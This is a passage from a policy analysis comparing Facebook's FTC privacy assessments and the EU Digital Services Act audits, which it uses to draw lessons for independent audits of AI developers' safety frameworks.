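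PwC's methods were also limited. PwC (2017) lists inquiry, observation and inspection or examination as its procedures, but not re-performance, the strongest kind of test. To find data in the wrong hands, an assessor would have had to trace it outside the company, for instance by sampling apps and asking what data each had collected and where it went next.

Facebook also controlled what PwC knew. The government alleged that Facebook never told PwC, its assessor, about the uneven enforcement. It is unclear from the published version of the audit whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. More than half of its 54 pages are fully redacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether PwC missed the affair or knew about it and thought it did not affect the opinion. A duty on the company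 to disclose incidents would have helped only if PwC didn't know. If it did know, the fault lay in how it judged the significance of what it knew.

In June 2015 and June 2017, the FTC wrote to Facebook with questions about the scope of an assessment, both times concerning companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook and PwC replied that subsidiaries which still ran independently were out of scope, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It was sensible to ask about this gap in coverage, but the scandal did not come from the acquired companies.

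Facebook had another problem in the period besides Cambridge Analytica. In April 2014 it announced that outside developers would lose access to data about users' friends, with a year's grace for existing apps. According to the complaint, it then privately let dozens of developers keep that access, some until June 2018. An assessor could have found this without hearing of any scandal by comparing Facebook's announcement with the system's list of apps that still received friends' data. The government's allegations never went to trial because Facebook settled the case, with a $5 billion penalty.

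### A stricter assessment of the same company

The settlement changed the assessor's job by requiring assessments to rest on the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on what management says (FTC, 2019). The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor. The chief executive must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

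The consultancy Protiviti (2021) delivered the first assessment under the new order, covering six months. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Protiviti found that Facebook had invested heavily in its programme but also reported gaps and weaknesses. Facebook's chief privacy officer, Protti (2021), wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

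The same company received a clean opinion under the old rules and a critical one under the new rules. The stricter method may not explain all of the change, because the new order also required more of the programme and no assessor would have wanted to repeat PwC's experience. The difference between the two opinions is still the best available evidence that the terms an assessor works under affect what the assessor finds.

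Several of these terms would be easy to apply to AI developers. A law could forbid a developer to mislead its auditor, require the auditor to draw its own samples, and let a regulator dismiss an auditor that performed badly. But auditors under the Illinois law will still measure a developer mainly against its own framework, as PwC measured Facebook. An AI framework might say that every customer with access to a restricted biology model has accepted the usage policy. As with Facebook's ticked boxes, the developer would pass every test of that promise, and the auditor would learn nothing about what customers did.

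Redaction is a harder problem to solve. Facebook's critics could not judge PwC's work because they could not read the redacted parts, and an AI developer has better reasons than Facebook had to keep details of its controls secret. A regulator could read the full text, but the FTC received PwC's report in 2017 and did not act on the problem until the press had exposed it.

### Europe's online platforms

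The yearly audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) come closest to testing risk controls that depend on algorithms. Article 37 requires every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover how a platform moderates content, sells advertising and recommends posts, and how it assesses and reduces "systemic risks" such as disinformation.

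The DSA's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and may not take a fee that depends on the result or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

A further regulation, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, requires auditors to reach reasonable assurance, meaning enough confidence to state that the platform complied. Under limited assurance, a weaker standard, they would only need to state that they had found no sign of a breach. Their evidence must be strong enough to reduce audit risk, the chance that they reach the wrong conclusion. They must also check that a platform's published reports are free of material errors. But the regulation doesn't define what makes an error material, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audits. Zornetta thinks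 that without shared benchmarks, reasonable assurance is in effect impossible to determine.

Auditors give a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable. If auditors cannot reach an opinion, they must explain why, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

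KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
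| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Published counts of the same reports don't always match. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, also by KPMG authors, counts 18 negative reports in the first year, probably because it includes the two without an overall opinion. Zornetta's table has 1,305 entries on single duties, of which 39, or 3 per cent, are "not compliant". Another 93 are "partly compliant", and in 110 the auditor reached no verdict. Counting the partly compliant entries as negative and excluding those without a verdict gives 11 per cent, the same as KPMG's rate, so a developer would have an incentive to quote the 3 per cent instead.

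### An opinion that almost everyone fails

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because almost every platform gets the same one. Suppose a platform has 70 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each. If the failures are independent, its chance of meeting them all is 0.94^70, or about 1 per cent. Facebook's privacy assessments had the opposite fault, because undemanding criteria made them too easy to pass. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. Booking.com's first auditor found it compliant with 33 of 80 duties and not compliant with 17, and could not reach a conclusion on the other 30. A table of conclusions on each of an AI developer's risk controls would be much more informative than a single verdict.

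Even at that level, an opinion may depend on the auditor as much as on the platform. Wikipedia met all 77 of its duties in the first year and had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Part of that change may come from how the conclusions were counted, because its second-year auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty under that article. Auditors also disagreed on how to treat open investigations by the European Commission, which enforces the DSA. X received no negative conclusions in the second year, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

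X is also the clearest case in which an auditor's conclusion can be compared with a regulator's. In the first year, the consultancy FTI Consulting found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary charges, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on the data-access article for any platform in the reports published that year. One case isn't enough to tell how often auditors are wrong, and regulators have finished few other investigations to check them against. When KPMG wrote, the Commission had opened 15 investigations and finished three, one with a fine and two with binding commitments.

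Critics blame the way the auditors worked. According to Zornetta, most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents and showed little sign of independent testing. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms themselves had defined benchmarks for compliance. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 16 of the first 19 audits, and many of the firms had done business with the platforms before. Few firms have both the independence and the expertise that the law requires.

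Deloitte, one of the auditors, found that platforms had interpreted the law's terms differently, and KPMG, another, found weak controls, late changes and poor documentation. Zalando, an online clothes shop, often had controls in place, but they were never good enough for its auditor to rely on, so the auditor had to test outcomes directly. Zornetta found that in the first year, auditors generally tested outcomes directly more often than they relied on controls. This is possible in a moderation audit because the auditor can pull a sample of removed posts and check whether each user received an explanation, but an auditor of an AI developer has no such sample of catastrophes to test.

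### Systemic risks and the length of a lapse

The DSA's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is the part of the law most like an AI safety framework. According to KPMG, some platforms did not estimate how likely or serious each risk was in the first year. Most had settled methods by the second year, but auditors still had more comments on this duty than on almost any other, which KPMG attributes to the law's broad and subjective wording. Auditors of several social media companies reached no conclusion because of open investigations. An AI auditor who followed that practice would reach no conclusion about an incident while officials were investigating it, which could be when the public most wanted one.

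The reports also give little information about how long faults lasted. Platforms did not all report on the same months, so they are hard to compare. Some auditors also had a category for duties that a platform had broken and repaired during the audit period, which KPMG groups under "positive with comments". If auditors treated the monitor of internal agents that read no sessions from March to May in the same way, they would give a favourable opinion with a comment, despite 92 days without monitoring.

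Regular audits under the Digital Services Act seem to have had some effect. The share of negative conclusions nearly halved in a year, although some of the fall could come from auditors and platforms agreeing on what the law means. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis yet of the largest platforms, and the reports ran to almost 3,000 pages.

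A second yearly audit can also check whether the repairs from the first one lasted. In the second year, platforms most often failed the rule that they must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors reached negative conclusions on this rule in 43 per cent of reports, and KPMG saw limited evidence of lasting repairs in this area.
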